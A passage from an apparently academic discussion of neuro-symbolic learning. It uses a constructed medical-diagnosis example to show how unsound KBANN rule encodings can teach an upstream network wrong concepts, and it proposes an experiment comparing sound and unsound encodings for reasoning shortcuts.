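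KBANN's near misses could have this effect. Suppose another network reads symptoms from medical records and passes them to KBANN's five diagnostic rules, whose weights are fixed. For an uninfected patient with all five symptoms and no positive test, the rules output 0.59, "infected". If the other network omits one symptom, the output drops to 0.48 and the diagnosis is correct. Training on diagnoses would therefore reward that network for misreporting the symptom. Unlike in the outbreak data, the label here contradicts the faulty output, so training to fit the label would corrupt the network's symptom concepts.

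These constructed cases show only that unsoundness can cause wrong reasons. To measure how often it does so in practice, an experiment would have to train the same network on the same data, using the same procedure, with correct and incorrect encodings of the same rules, and then compare the concepts of networks with equal label accuracy.

A good argument for Odense and d'Avila Garcez's general definition of encoding is that it would make it possible to extend the shortcut results, which cover only a few methods, to others. The overview already takes a step in this direction. It considers every reasoning layer that gives the logically correct label when the concepts are certain, and shows that all such layers share the same deterministic shortcuts. But sound encodings of the rules also meet this condition, so extending the results would show that sound encodings as a class are vulnerable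 to shortcuts, but would not show that unsound ones suffer from them more.
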